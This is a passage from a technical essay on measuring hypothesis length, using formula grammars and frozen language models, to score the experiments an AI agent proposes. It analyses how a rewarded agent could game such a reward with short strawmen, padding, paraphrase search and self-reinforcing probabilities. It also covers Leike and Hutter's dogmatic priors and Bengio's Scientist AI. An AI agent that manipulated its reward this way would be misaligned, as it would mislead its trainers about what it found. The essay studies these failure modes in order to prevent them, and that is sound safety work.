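Since every language makes some strawmen too short, the trainer could use several and reward only what they agree on. Suppose that the strawman C takes 26 bits in one language and 18 in another, while A takes 20 bits and B takes 22 in both. These are the lengths from the earlier examples, and the expected gains for the two experiments can be combined in several ways:

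| Method | Expected gain from testing C, in bits | Expected gain from testing B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First language only | 0.096 | 0.717 |
| Second language only | 0.792 | 0.276 |
| Average the credences, then compute the gain | 0.963 | 0.537 |
| Average the two gains | 0.444 | 0.497 |
| Use the lower gain | 0.096 | 0.276 |

Averaging the credences is the worst choice here, because a strawman needs to be short in only one language to get a large share of the credence. Using the lowest information gain across the languages works best. An experiment then earns a high reward only if it is informative under every language, so a strawman has to be short in all of them.

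This makes the reward more conservative. If B took 40 bits in a third language, the lowest gain from testing it would drop to almost zero, even if the other two languages were reasonable. Each added language can block a good experiment as well as a bad one, so the trainer should include only languages that suit the subject. The method also doesn't help with the hypothesis "no effect", which is short in almost any language.

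The languages have to differ in ways that matter. Desmond applied the same approach to inflation, the rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. The task was to find a formula for the energy of the field that drove it, as a function of the field's strength φ. There are effectively only three measured numbers to test it against. Desmond tried two sets of operators, and with equal prices both gave the same winner:

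exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

This agreement means little because both sets include the exponential function, and repeating it adds little to a formula's description length. Desmond considers the formula unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particle physics. When the description lengths were based on a collection of published inflation theories, the two sets of operators ranked two other formulas first, θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ). No formula came first every time, so a trainer who kept only the conclusions that held in every language would keep none of these, which is the right result with so few data.

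A frozen Python library is probably the best general choice for computing rewards, but a small grammar is better when it can cover the subject. For equations, a formula language with fitted description lengths is a useful second language. The table compares the options, assuming that the trainer fixes the language in advance and runs the hypotheses in a sandbox.

| Language | How to compute length | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What it expresses badly or not at all |
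|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Count the digits | Use of libraries; vague wording | Padding; constant predictions in 8 or 9 bits; odd preferences among arithmetic operations | Decimals and most scientific concepts, which become very long |
| Python without imports | Count syntax-tree nodes, tokens or characters | Use of libraries; vague wording | Padding with redundant code; short strawmen | Special functions such as erf, which become hundreds of bits longer |
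| Python with frozen libraries | The same, with the libraries free for every hypothesis | Private modules; vague wording | Padding; strawmen that are short because a library function fits them | Concepts that the libraries lack, which need long definitions |
| ZendoWorld's rule grammar | Add the logarithms of the number of alternatives at each choice | Vague wording; most padding, if the trainer searches for the shortest form; all strawmen, if the trainer writes the list | Short rules that fit the data so far | Rules that need a missing predicate; other subjects |
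| Formulas with equal prices | Multiply the number of nodes by the logarithm of the number of symbols, then add the constants | Hidden data in constants, if their precision counts; padding in small formulas | Short, odd formulas such as x^x | Procedures and mechanisms with many steps |
| Formulas with fitted prices | Add the fitted price of each symbol or combination, then the constants | The same, and many odd formulas | Conventional-looking strawmen | The same, and new combinations start at a disadvantage |

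## A frozen language model as the measure of length

The formula languages in the previous section base their code lengths on at most a few thousand equations. A language model is trained on a large share of what people have published, including prose and code as well as formulas, and it can assign a probability to any text. A trainer can therefore use one as the reference language. The trainer freezes the model's parameters, writes a fixed prompt describing the subject, and calculates the probability the model assigns to each hypothesis as a continuation of that prompt.

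### Bits, token by token

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The length of a hypothesis h is

L(h) = Σ log₂ [1 / p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)], summing over the tokens of h and an end marker

Suppose the prompt describes a drop of dye in still water and the hypothesis is "The dye spreads by diffusion." With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

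| Token | Probability | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 1 |
| dye | 1/2 | 1 |
| spreads | 1/8 | 3 |
| by | 1/4 | 2 |
| diffusion | 1/2 | 1 |
| full stop | 1/2 | 1 |
| end marker | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole text | 1/1,024 | 10 |

"The dye spreads by magnetism" has the same number of tokens. If the model gives "magnetism" a probability of 1/4,096 and the other tokens take the same number of bits as before, this hypothesis takes 21 bits, and the odds against it are 2,048 to one. A rule that counts words or tokens, like the one Piriyakulkij and colleagues use, would give the two hypotheses equal odds.

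These lengths correspond to a real code that uses the end marker as its stop symbol. The arithmetic coder described earlier can turn any text into a codeword of about this length, and a decoder with the same model can recover the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the four-letter text AIXI. After the fourth letter, the coder's segment is about 0.019 wide, which corresponds to 5.7 bits, and the codeword, 0101010, has seven bits. According to *Lossless Compression* (2025), the excess is typically under two bits for a whole sequence, however long. A scoring rule can skip the coding and use 2^-L directly, which is the model's probability for the text.

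A decoder also needs the model itself. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but counting the parameters brings the total to 14 times the original size. Every hypothesis shares the model, as it would any common interpreter, so its size cancels when hypotheses are compared.

Rounding errors matter more in decoding than in training. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, explain that the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and that even a tiny mismatch can garble the rest of a message. Training only compares the lengths of hypotheses. If the scores the model turns into probabilities are off by at most 0.001, the length of a 100-token hypothesis changes by at most 0.29 bits. Measuring the whole list on one machine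 is still sensible.

### What becomes cheap and what becomes expensive

Predictable padding adds little length under a language model. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that as the sentence "Answer is A" is repeated, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rises from 0.03 to almost 1, so the length of "A" falls from 5 bits to nearly zero. At a fixed 16.6 bits per token, ten extra copies of a seven-token sentence would add 1,162 bits. Under a language model, most of the length of a late copy is the bit or so needed to indicate that the text continues.

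Padding one part of a hypothesis with repetition can also increase or decrease the measured length of an unrelated later part. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to thirty times and measured its probability at two places. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off. In a new sentence after the copies, it rose at first and then fell, in all 13 models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability in the new sentence averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty, a difference of 1.8 bits.

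Private notation adds many bits to a hypothesis's measured length. No model can predict random letters, so ten of them add at least 47 bits on average. If a hypothesis defines a new term and then uses it, the first appearance adds many bits and later ones add far fewer, because the definition is already in the model's context. This roughly reproduces the rule that each hypothesis's length must include its own definitions, without anyone having to enforce it.

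This measure also lets an agent gain reward by padding the hypothesis it favours, so that the hypothesis looks improbable before the agent confirms it. The agent can no longer rely on repetition, but it can use strange variable names or put a string of nonsense in a comment. The trainer still needs to strip comments, standardise variable names and run a rewriter.

Familiar ideas have a short description length even when their full statement is long, because a model trained on many textbooks can predict most of a standard derivation from its first line. Measuring length this way lowers the credence of bizarre strawmen such as magnetic dye, but does little to lower that of "no effect", which is both short and familiar.

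### Hypotheses in English, with a prior tuned to people

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) is an early test of this kind of prior. In the Number Game, people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. Ellis used one language model to propose concepts in English and translate them into Python. The prior for each concept was the probability that a second, smaller model assigned to the English sentence.

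The likelihood assumed that examples come at random from the concept's members between 1 and 100, apart from a small error rate. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, this favours "powers of two", which has seven members, over "even numbers", which has fifty. Each example adds log₂(50/7) = 2.84 bits in favour of "powers of two", so after four examples it would have the higher posterior probability even if its wording were 11 bits longer.

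With 50 to 100 proposed concepts, this prior fit the average ratings of eight people fairly well. Ellis then replaced it with a tuned prior, which fit very closely. A separate network turned each sentence into 384 numbers representing its meaning, and Ellis fitted a weight for each number so that the system's predictions matched human judgements.

Tuning mattered more for logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object", on which 1,596 people had been tested. The tuned system explained 81% of the variance in their responses. The untuned prior did much worse. Ellis calls it "highly sensitive to syntax", possibly because a complex concept can be worded in many ways. The tuned system also predicted that people would quickly learn two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", which a comparison system with 28 hand-picked primitives could not express.

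A tuned prior of this kind gives credences for a list of hypotheses, but its scores don't come from a code, so they aren't description lengths in bits. It also predicts what people find natural, which is close to what a trainer needs to control strawmen, but nobody has yet collected judgements of naturalness for hypotheses in chemistry or cosmology.

### Sampling from the prior instead of scoring with it

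Several later systems use a language model's prior without computing the probability of any hypothesis. If a model writes 1,000 hypotheses, those with higher probability under the model turn up more often, so weighting each sample by its fit to the data already accounts for the prior.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) applied this to statistics. A user describes a problem in ordinary words, a language model writes about a thousand statistical programs for it, and the system averages their predictions, weighted by how probable each program makes the data. In one problem, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. A plain average of the programs gave a 57% chance of rain the next day. The weighted average gave 79%, because one program that modelled runs of wet and dry days fitted the data far better than the rest.

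The results were mixed. For an opinion-polling problem and a temperature-forecasting problem, the weighted average was not obviously better than the plain one. In a problem about the density of gold along a rod, only about 1% of the programs ran, but with 150 measurements the weighted average was clearly better.

Domke also shows that sampling works well only if the prior is broad. If the model writes the right kind of program once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it, and no amount of data can give weight to a program that wasn't sampled.

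There were two reasons for not computing the prior probability directly. Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, and models write better programs if they reason first. Many passages of reasoning could lead to the same program, so computing its probability would require summing over all of them. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), which keeps a weighted set of hypotheses in plain language, also samples hypotheses from the model's prior without computing their probabilities under it.

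Neither obstacle has to stop a trainer from scoring an agent's list. The agent has already written the text, so the frozen model doesn't have to reason or write anything. With an open model, the trainer can compute the probability of a particular text after a fixed prompt by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its tokens. The trainer still can't compute the total probability of an idea across all its possible wordings.

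### Python programs and a limit on the number of questions

Chan and Cotterell's work is the closest to the scoring rule in this account because it combines a language-model prior with a choice of experiments. The learner must identify a hidden Python function. It sees one or more input-output examples, then chooses further inputs and receives the correct output for each.

A language model writes 64 candidate programs from the examples. The algorithm runs them on 64 test inputs and merges those that give the same outputs on all of them, so each behaviour class has the combined weight of its members. It then picks the test input with the highest expected information gain about which class is correct. The candidates are deterministic, so this gain equals the entropy of their predicted outputs. After receiving the answer, the algorithm drops every program that predicted a different output, and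 when too few remain, it samples new ones from the model. It stops when one class holds more than half the weight.

Description length puts a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the correct class starts with weight w, and every answer is guaranteed to carry at least γ bits, meaning that even the most expected answer has a probability of no more than 2^-γ. Each answer then multiplies the correct class's weight by at least 2^γ. The weight has to pass one half, so the number of questions T satisfies

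T ≤ (1/γ) · log₂ [1/(2w)], rounded down, + 1

If γ is 1, ten questions are enough for a weight w of 2^-10 and twenty for a weight of 2^-20. Each extra bit of description length therefore adds at most one question when every question splits the weight evenly.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm returns the correct class. The algorithm returns a wrong one exactly when some class that started with more weight than the correct one agrees with every answer received. If the prior strongly favours a plausible mistake, the algorithm will therefore return that mistake unless one of the questions exposes it.

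A second result links description length to reliability. If a program of L bits agrees with the hidden function on N random inputs, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new inputs is at most (0.693 · L + 3.0)/N. With 64 inputs, the bound is 15.5% for a 10-bit program. For a 100-bit program, which is probably more realistic in Python, the bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a set of 1,114 functions between 2 and 74 lines long, with six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared it with an agent built on the same model that chose its own inputs and decided when to stop. The largest improvement came with ten starting examples, where Olmo3-7B's share of correct functions rose from 11.3% to 33.2%. With one starting example, Qwen2.5-7B needed 9.0 examples in total instead of 19.5. The table shows the accuracy with one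 starting example. Its last column gives the share of correct answers among the runs in which one class passed half the weight.

| Model | Agent alone | With the algorithm | Correct when one class passed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 33% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 48% |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 28% |
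| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 29% |

Ministral-8B did worse with the algorithm, and also with ten starting examples. In 40% of its runs with one starting example, none of its programs matched all the answers.

Choosing inputs by expected information gain made the questions more efficient but hardly affected accuracy. These questions guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits each, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for inputs chosen at random or for variety, but for every model, the accuracies of all the selection methods were within six points of each other. Accuracy depended most on whether the model had written a correct program at all, and it was still rising at 256 candidates.

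The explicit prior weights had a similarly limited effect. The first batch of programs is sampled directly from the prior, so all programs that fit the examples get equal weight. Computed probabilities matter only for later batches, which the model writes after seeing more answers, because they correct for the changed prompt. When Chan and Cotterell dropped this correction, every model needed more examples (8.75 instead of 6.28 for Olmo3-7B), but accuracy did not change significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for language models as a source of hypotheses than for log-probability as a measure of length. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* also supports this conclusion. On tasks such as recognising prime numbers, programs proposed by a language model often captured the exact rule behind a small set of examples, while networks trained on the examples did not generalise reliably.

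### A prior that is too sure of itself

If the prior were well calibrated, a class with more than half the weight would be right more than half the time, but the last column of the table is below 50% for every model. Part of the shortfall arises because a separate program marked the answers by searching for any input on which they failed, including inputs outside the 64 used to define the classes. But Chan and Cotterell also compared the classes directly, before any questions were asked, and found that the top class was correct far less often than its weight implied. They add that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated against human expectations.

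The usual remedy for overconfidence is a temperature T above 1. Suppose that on old questions with known answers, the model gives its top hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and the only rival 0.1, but the top hypothesis is right 60% of the time. The odds should be 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. In bits, the log odds should be 0.585 instead of 3.17, so T should be about 5.4.

Raising the temperature works against the purpose of the prior when an agent writes the list. In the running example, with lengths of 20, 22 and 26 bits, a temperature of 5.4 raises the strawman's credence from 0.012 to 0.21. The expected gain from testing the strawman rises from 0.096 bits to 0.74, not far below the 0.93 for testing the serious rival. A temperature fitted to honest lists gives strawmen too much credence, because honest lists contain few hypotheses that deserve almost none. The trainer would have to fit the temperature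 on lists that include strawmen, or accept an overconfident prior and rely on the data to correct it.

### Probable wording and true claims

The probability a language model assigns to wording can carry a surprising amount of information about results, even though the model predicts text, and people write many false things and leave many true things unwritten. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) paired genuine abstracts with copies altered to report a different result. Picking the abstract with the higher probability under a language model identified the genuine one more often than human experts did. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) repeated the test with models trained on text written backwards, and they also matched or beat the experts.

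Ranking two texts correctly is much easier than giving them sensible odds. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* illustrates the method with two texts whose perplexities are 1.459 and 2.173. Perplexity is two to the power of the average number of bits per token, so the difference is 0.575 bits per token. If each text had 200 tokens, the odds in favour of the genuine result would be about 10^34 to one, which no neuroscientist would accept before seeing the data.

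Some of a hypothesis's measured length is unrelated to its claim. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that language models are biased toward common words, whatever the context. Weakening this bias in a small Llama model improved its accuracy on school mathematics problems. The bias therefore adds length to a hypothesis that needs rare technical words, but not to a strawman written in everyday language.

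A small change in wording can reverse a claim while barely changing its length. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) gives the example of two statistical programs that differ in one token, "Poisson" or "NegativeBinomial", and imply very different amounts of variation. An agent can therefore write a strawman by copying its favourite hypothesis and changing "rises" to "falls". If the language model gives "rises" a probability of 0.6 and "falls" 0.3, the strawman is only one bit longer. If these are the only two hypotheses, their credences are 2/3 and 1/3, and refuting the strawman has an expected gain of 0.918 bits. A model trained on the subject may give "falls" a much lower probability, but its training provides no basis for doing so on a new question.

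The main reply is that the prior only has to give low probability to claims that nobody would make, and a model of what people write is suited to that. The model is least useful for reversed claims on new questions, but a test of "rises" against "falls" may well be worth running in those cases. If earlier data already settle the direction, updating on them by Bayes' rule should have lowered the strawman's credence before the agent proposes the experiment.

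### Prompts and famous names

The measured length of a hypothesis depends on the text before it. In one of Domke's problems, a coin had landed heads 14 times out of 20. The system gave different estimates of the coin's bias depending on whether the user described it as fresh from the mint, apparently standard or visibly bent. This was intended, since the description gave information about the coin. But wording can also matter when it carries no information about the answer. Chan and Cotterell tried four prompts at six sampling temperatures, and no prompt was best for every model. Accuracy varied across the combinations by 18 points for Ministral-8B and by 7 to 15 for the other models, though a few points could be due to chance.

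If the trainer put the laboratory notebook in the prompt, a rewarded agent could exploit this by writing its strawman in the notebook before listing it. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that when a text appears a second time in a model's context, its surprisal, or length in bits, is close to zero. A long and absurd hypothesis could then take only a few bits. Scoring the whole list as one text has a similar effect, because a paraphrase takes fewer bits once the original has appeared.

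The trainer can prevent this by writing the prompt before the agent starts and measuring each hypothesis after that same prompt, with none of the agent's other text in the context. The prompt still favours some hypotheses, as any choice of language does, but the agent can't influence which prompt is used.

Naming a famous theory is another way to make a long hypothesis measure as short. "General relativity explains the drift" takes only a few tokens, which often occur together, and the interpreter has to supply the equations. If the agent names a theory that obviously doesn't apply, it gets a short strawman that looks respectable. Names can also reveal information in programs, so Chan and Cotterell used a version of CodeARC in which every function has the same meaningless name.

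Measuring the length of the program that makes the predictions, with standardised names, removes the shortcut, because the program has to contain the equations. The equations will still add little length if the model has memorised them. This seems right when the theory is a serious candidate, but wrong when the agent has borrowed it from another field. Fitted formula languages have the same weakness. Describing the subject in the prompt helps, because relativity is less predictable after a page about dye in water than after a page about orbits.

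### Text tuned to the measure

An agent can try many wordings of a strawman and keep the shortest. Suppose the lengths of one claim's paraphrases roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 bits. The shortest of 1,000 would be about 16 bits below the average, which multiplies the strawman's odds by about 75,000. Reinforcement learning will favour whatever wording happened to earn more reward, so the agent doesn't have to search deliberately.

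Searching for high-probability text can also produce strange results. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) explains that models that always choose the most probable next token tend to repeat themselves because each repetition makes an already probable sentence even more probable. An agent looking for high-probability text could drift towards stock phrases and loops that no scientist would write.

The code itself limits this, because the Kraft inequality keeps short descriptions scarce under a language model too. A preamble that makes the strawman more predictable doesn't escape the count either, because the length of the whole is

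L(preamble and h) = L(preamble) + L(h | preamble)

The trick works only if the preamble saves more bits than it adds. Requiring the text to run as a program and make definite predictions also rules out most of the strange strings.

None of this prevents the agent from searching among paraphrases for one with a shorter measured length. The best response is to run the same search on every hypothesis, using the rewriter described earlier, so that the serious ones are also measured at their shortest. The trainer can also measure lengths with several frozen models from different developers and base the reward on the smallest of the resulting gains. This should help if a wording that is unusually short under one model has an ordinary length under another. But models trained on much the same text may share many of their quirks.

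### When the agent and the measure share parameters

The agent is a language model, so it could measure the length of its own hypotheses, but training would then distort the measurements. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded text more probable, and text that the agent finds more probable would be measured as shorter. Each time the agent is rewarded for refuting a strawman, training raises the probability of the tokens in the strawman. This reduces the strawman's length and raises its credence, so the agent gets a larger reward for refuting it the next time.

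In the running example, suppose training makes the strawman C 64 times as probable, with no change to its wording, and leaves the probabilities of the other two hypotheses as they were. C's length drops from 26 bits to 20, the same as the favourite, A, and its credence rises from 0.012 to 0.444. The expected gain from testing C rises from 0.096 bits to 0.991. If the trainer rewards realised gain, refuting C now yields 0.848 bits instead of 0.018.

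No experiment has yet tested this loop directly, but indirect evidence suggests that further training changes what a model's probabilities measure. In the neuroscience test, chat-tuned versions of the models did systematically worse than the originals. *The Direction of Ignorance* finds that training for reasoning weakens the general preference for common words. In both cases the measure shifted even though the model wasn't rewarded for shifting it. An agent rewarded according to lengths computed from its own probabilities would be pushed steadily in one direction.

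The remedy is to measure length with a separate copy of the language model whose parameters never change. The copy can start from the same parameters as the agent. It then assigns shorter lengths to text in the agent's natural style, but it does so for serious hypotheses and strawmen alike, and training the agent further can't change the lengths it assigns.

The frozen copy doesn't learn about new discoveries, so the concepts they introduce continue to take many bits to describe. If the trainer eventually replaces the copy, the new model should not descend from the rewarded agent or have learned from the agent's hypotheses. Otherwise, the new model would have already learned the strawmen that the agent has repeated for months, and they would take few bits to describe.

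## How far evidence and separate roles correct the prior

Each way of measuring description length leaves the agent some room to shift the credences. This matters because an agent rewarded for experiments collects its reward while the data are still correcting the prior. The common reply that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior rests on a sound theorem, but that theorem is about forecasting.

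### What a bad prior costs a forecaster

Suppose the true hypothesis, h*, is on the list. The list as a whole gives the data the probability

p(data) = Σ w(h) · P(data | h), summing over h

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for h*:

p(data) ≥ w(h*) · P(data | h*)

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about code lengths:

log₂ [1/p(data)] ≤ log₂ [1/P(data | h*)] + log₂ [1/w(h*)]

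The left side is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the weighted list. The first term on the right is the number needed by someone who knew the truth from the start. The difference between the two, the regret, cannot exceed log₂ [1/w(h*)] bits, however many experiments follow. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, derives the convergence of predictions from this inequality. If h* predicts every result with certainty and starts with a weight of 2^-20, the probabilities that the list gives to wrong results add up to less than 14 over all future experiments.

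In the running example, A takes 20 bits, B takes 22 and C takes 26. Suppose that B is true and that every experiment gives a result four times as probable under B as under A or C, which is 2 bits of evidence for B. The table shows what happens if the agent has padded B by 10 bits.

| Experiments so far | Credence of B without padding | Credence of B with ten bits of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.0002 |
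| 1 | 0.496 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.198 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.496 |
| 7 | 0.9998 | 0.798 |

The padded column lags by exactly five experiments, because each experiment offsets 2 of the ten bits. The regret bound rises from 2.34 bits to 12.02. This loss is trivial for a forecaster who will see thousands of results, and to that extent the reply is right.

Larger distortions take much longer to correct. Changing the reference language can shift description lengths by up to a constant, and Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for a constant, "maybe even 2^30". A shift of 100 bits against the truth would take 50 experiments to offset, and a shift of 2^30 bits would take more than half a billion.

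The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In 50 yes-or-no experiments, a forecaster who always says 50% has a regret of at most 50 bits, so a bound of 60 bits doesn't guarantee better forecasts than that. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out the same problem for Solomonoff's predictor when the shortest program for the data has more bits than there are predictions.

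### Paying the agent for the correction

If the trainer rewards realised gain, it rewards the agent for correcting the prior. When predictions are certain, a result to which the list gave probability s yields log₂(1/s) bits of gain, and encoding that result with the list takes the same number of bits. Over a whole investigation, the agent's reward therefore equals the forecaster's loss. If B is the only hypothesis left at the end, both equal log₂[1/w(B)], which is 2.34 bits with the original lengths and 12.02 with the padding. The theorem guarantees that data will correct the prior, but the trainer rewards the agent for correcting a distortion that the agent introduced.

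The agent also earns its reward early, from the same decisive experiment that first removes the "no effect" strawman from the list. Convergence on one list helps little if the agent writes a new list each round, so the fixed reserve for late hypotheses matters more here than any limit theorem.

When the reward is expected gain, padding does damage by changing which experiments the agent chooses. Padding B by ten bits cuts the expected gain from testing B from 0.717 bits to 0.003, while testing the strawman C has an expected gain of 0.115 bits. A and B make the same prediction in the experiment that tests C, so its result never favors B over A. The five experiments that would undo the padding now have some of the lowest expected gains. The regret bound still holds, because it covers only the experiments the agent runs, and A predicts those correctly.

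### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove how bad this can get for an agent that chooses its own data. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior over all computable environments, with rewards between 0 and 1.

Their construction starts from any computable policy π, for instance "always run the same experiment", and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ of all environments predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

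ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small number, say 0.01. Every environment keeps some weight, so ξ′ still counts as a universal prior. In effect, somebody has picked a reference language in which hell takes one bit to describe.

While the agent follows π, ν assigns every observation the same probability as ξ does, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights at 100 to 1 and the credence in hell at 1/(1 + ε) = 0.990. Deviating from π is worth at most 0.0099, because it earns nothing if hell is real and at most 1 otherwise. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts, so the agent follows π as long as that exceeds 0.01. It would stick with a policy worth 0.02 even if another would earn close to 1, and because it never deviates, it never makes the observation that would refute hell. This is consistent with the regret bound, since the agent's forecasts of what it does observe can still be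 excellent.

A second construction in the same paper makes an agent with a lifetime of m steps indifferent between all actions. The reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as instructions to flip or keep each of the agent's yes-or-no actions. All patterns of flips have equal weight, so every course of action has the same expected result.

This carries over only partly to an agent rewarded for information, because the lack of reward in hell doesn't deter it. If its credence that deviating is safe is 0.0099, trying it has an expected gain of 0.080 bits, while repeating a fully predictable experiment gains nothing. Leike and Hutter therefore suggest making AIXI optimistic or adding an exploration component similar to that of knowledge-seeking agents. But the incentive to explore shrinks quickly as the prior becomes more lopsided. If the neglected possibility has a credence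 of 2^-20, testing it has an expected gain of only 0.00002 bits, less than the agent would expect from testing almost any strawman.

Realised gain is less vulnerable here, as it is with any unconventional hypothesis the agent has good reason to believe. Under either scheme, the trainer can also reserve a share of the experiments, choose them without the length prior, and give no reward for them. If one experiment in four separates A from B in this way, the evidence offsets the ten bits of padding after twenty experiments.

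### Convergence or computability

Solomonoff's supporters also use a broader version of the convergence argument to defend the choice of language. Different universal machines give different Solomonoff priors, but these all converge as data accumulate, so the choice should stop mattering. Neth argues that this defence conflicts with another one that the supporters need.

The convergence defence relies on a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two priors assign probability zero to the same events, then with probability one the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks towards zero as both are updated on the same data. The invariance theorem implies that any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition. The other defence addresses the objection that a Solomonoff prior cannot be computed. A program can approximate it by searching for short descriptions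 for a limited time and using the best it finds.

Someone who uses such an approximation loses the guarantee of convergence, because of an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior p, a program can generate a sequence by working out at each step which bit is more probable under p and writing the other one. Because p never gives the next bit more than a 50% chance, the probability of the sequence so far at least halves with each bit, and the whole sequence has probability zero under p. If p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and the program writes 0 when the bits are equally likely, the sequence is 000000…, and after a million zeros p still gives another zero a 50% chance. Another computable prior may well give the same sequence positive probability. The two priors then differ on which events have probability zero, and a theorem by Michael Nielsen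 and Rush Stewart implies that at least one of them gives positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives them towards complete disagreement.

Someone who insists on convergence for every computable pattern has to keep the true Solomonoff prior, which no scientist or machine can use.

Neth considers two possible solutions. One is to require all acceptable approximations to agree about what is impossible. They would then have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of substantive assumption Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid. The other is to say that one's real credences are the Solomonoff ones and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth answers that a physical agent can probably only have a computable prior, though he admits that what makes a prior an agent's own is a hard question.

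The dilemma is serious for anyone who claims that a universal prior needs no assumptions about the world, but much less serious for a trainer, who has to make such assumptions anyway. If two computable priors give positive weight to every hypothesis on one shared list, they agree about which events are impossible. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies, so their predictions almost surely converge as they are updated on the same evidence. They can't recover a hypothesis that neither language can express. Neth also notes that convergence, even where it holds, gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after a finite number of emeralds. This limit matters for training because rewards depend on finite data.

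### Scientist AI

Evidence corrects the prior slowly, and the agent can influence that evidence, so the alternative is to change who writes the hypotheses and who benefits from the credences assigned to them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does this, called Scientist AI. It uses a description-length prior and is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One neural network generates theories, and another answers questions by averaging over them.

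The theory generator doesn't try to find the best theory. It should write each theory as often as that theory deserves, given the prior and the data. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are one way of training for this. Let q(h) be the probability that the network writes h, and let

R(h) = 2^-L(h) · P(data | h)

In a common form of the training objective, for text written token by token, the loss on h is

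(log₂ [Z · q(h) / R(h)])²

where Z is a single number that the network learns along the way. The loss is zero for every hypothesis only if q(h) = R(h)/Z, which is exactly the credence that Bayes' rule assigns.

With the running example's lengths and no data, R is proportional to 64 for A, 16 for B and 1 for C. A network trained to maximise R would write A every time. Under the matching objective, it should write A 79% of the time, B 20% and C 1%. If it wrote C half the time, the loss on C would be (log₂ 40.5)² = 28.5, so the network would be penalised for writing strawmen instead of rewarded. A copy of A with ten bits of padding should appear about a thousand times less often than A.

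A third network proposes experiments, each with a probability that rises with the information it should yield about the theories. Bengio and colleagues would estimate this information gain from simulated cases by choosing an experiment, drawing a theory from the generator, and drawing a result that fits the theory. They would use the expected gain to train the network that chooses experiments, but never the one that writes theories. No network is rewarded for refuting a theory it wrote, which removes the incentive for strawmen, padding and paraphrases.

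Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but don't answer it. Researchers had so far tried the training method only on theories in particular domains, short enough for networks far smaller than frontier models to handle. The generator can also miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a visually impaired person with an altimeter who has to find every mountain in the world and can be sure only of the places they have visited. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the network all existing human theories as candidates, so that the candidates at least include any rival that scientists already take seriously.

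Limited computing power adds another bias. To compute a theory's likelihood, the system has to work out what the theory predicts, and if that takes too much computation, it will tend to underestimate the likelihood. For large molecules, it would rate rougher chemical rules above the equations of quantum physics. This is sensible for making predictions, but it gives a strawman that is easy to compute an advantage over a true theory that is hard to compute, even when the two are equally long.

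One of their safety arguments depends on the language in which theories are written. A theory with a hidden agenda would need extra bits, and ten extra bits would divide its prior by 1,024. This works if goals take many bits to write. They probably do when theories are written as programs, but a mind with intentions takes only a few words to describe in English, as the example of the angry lightning-thrower showed.

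A team led by Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero wrote *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which LawZero announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper considers a predictor trained to approximate Bayesian credences, where the consequences of releasing a prediction never serve as a reward. It proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such predictors are. The idea is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare in a network before training, and training doesn't directly reward them.

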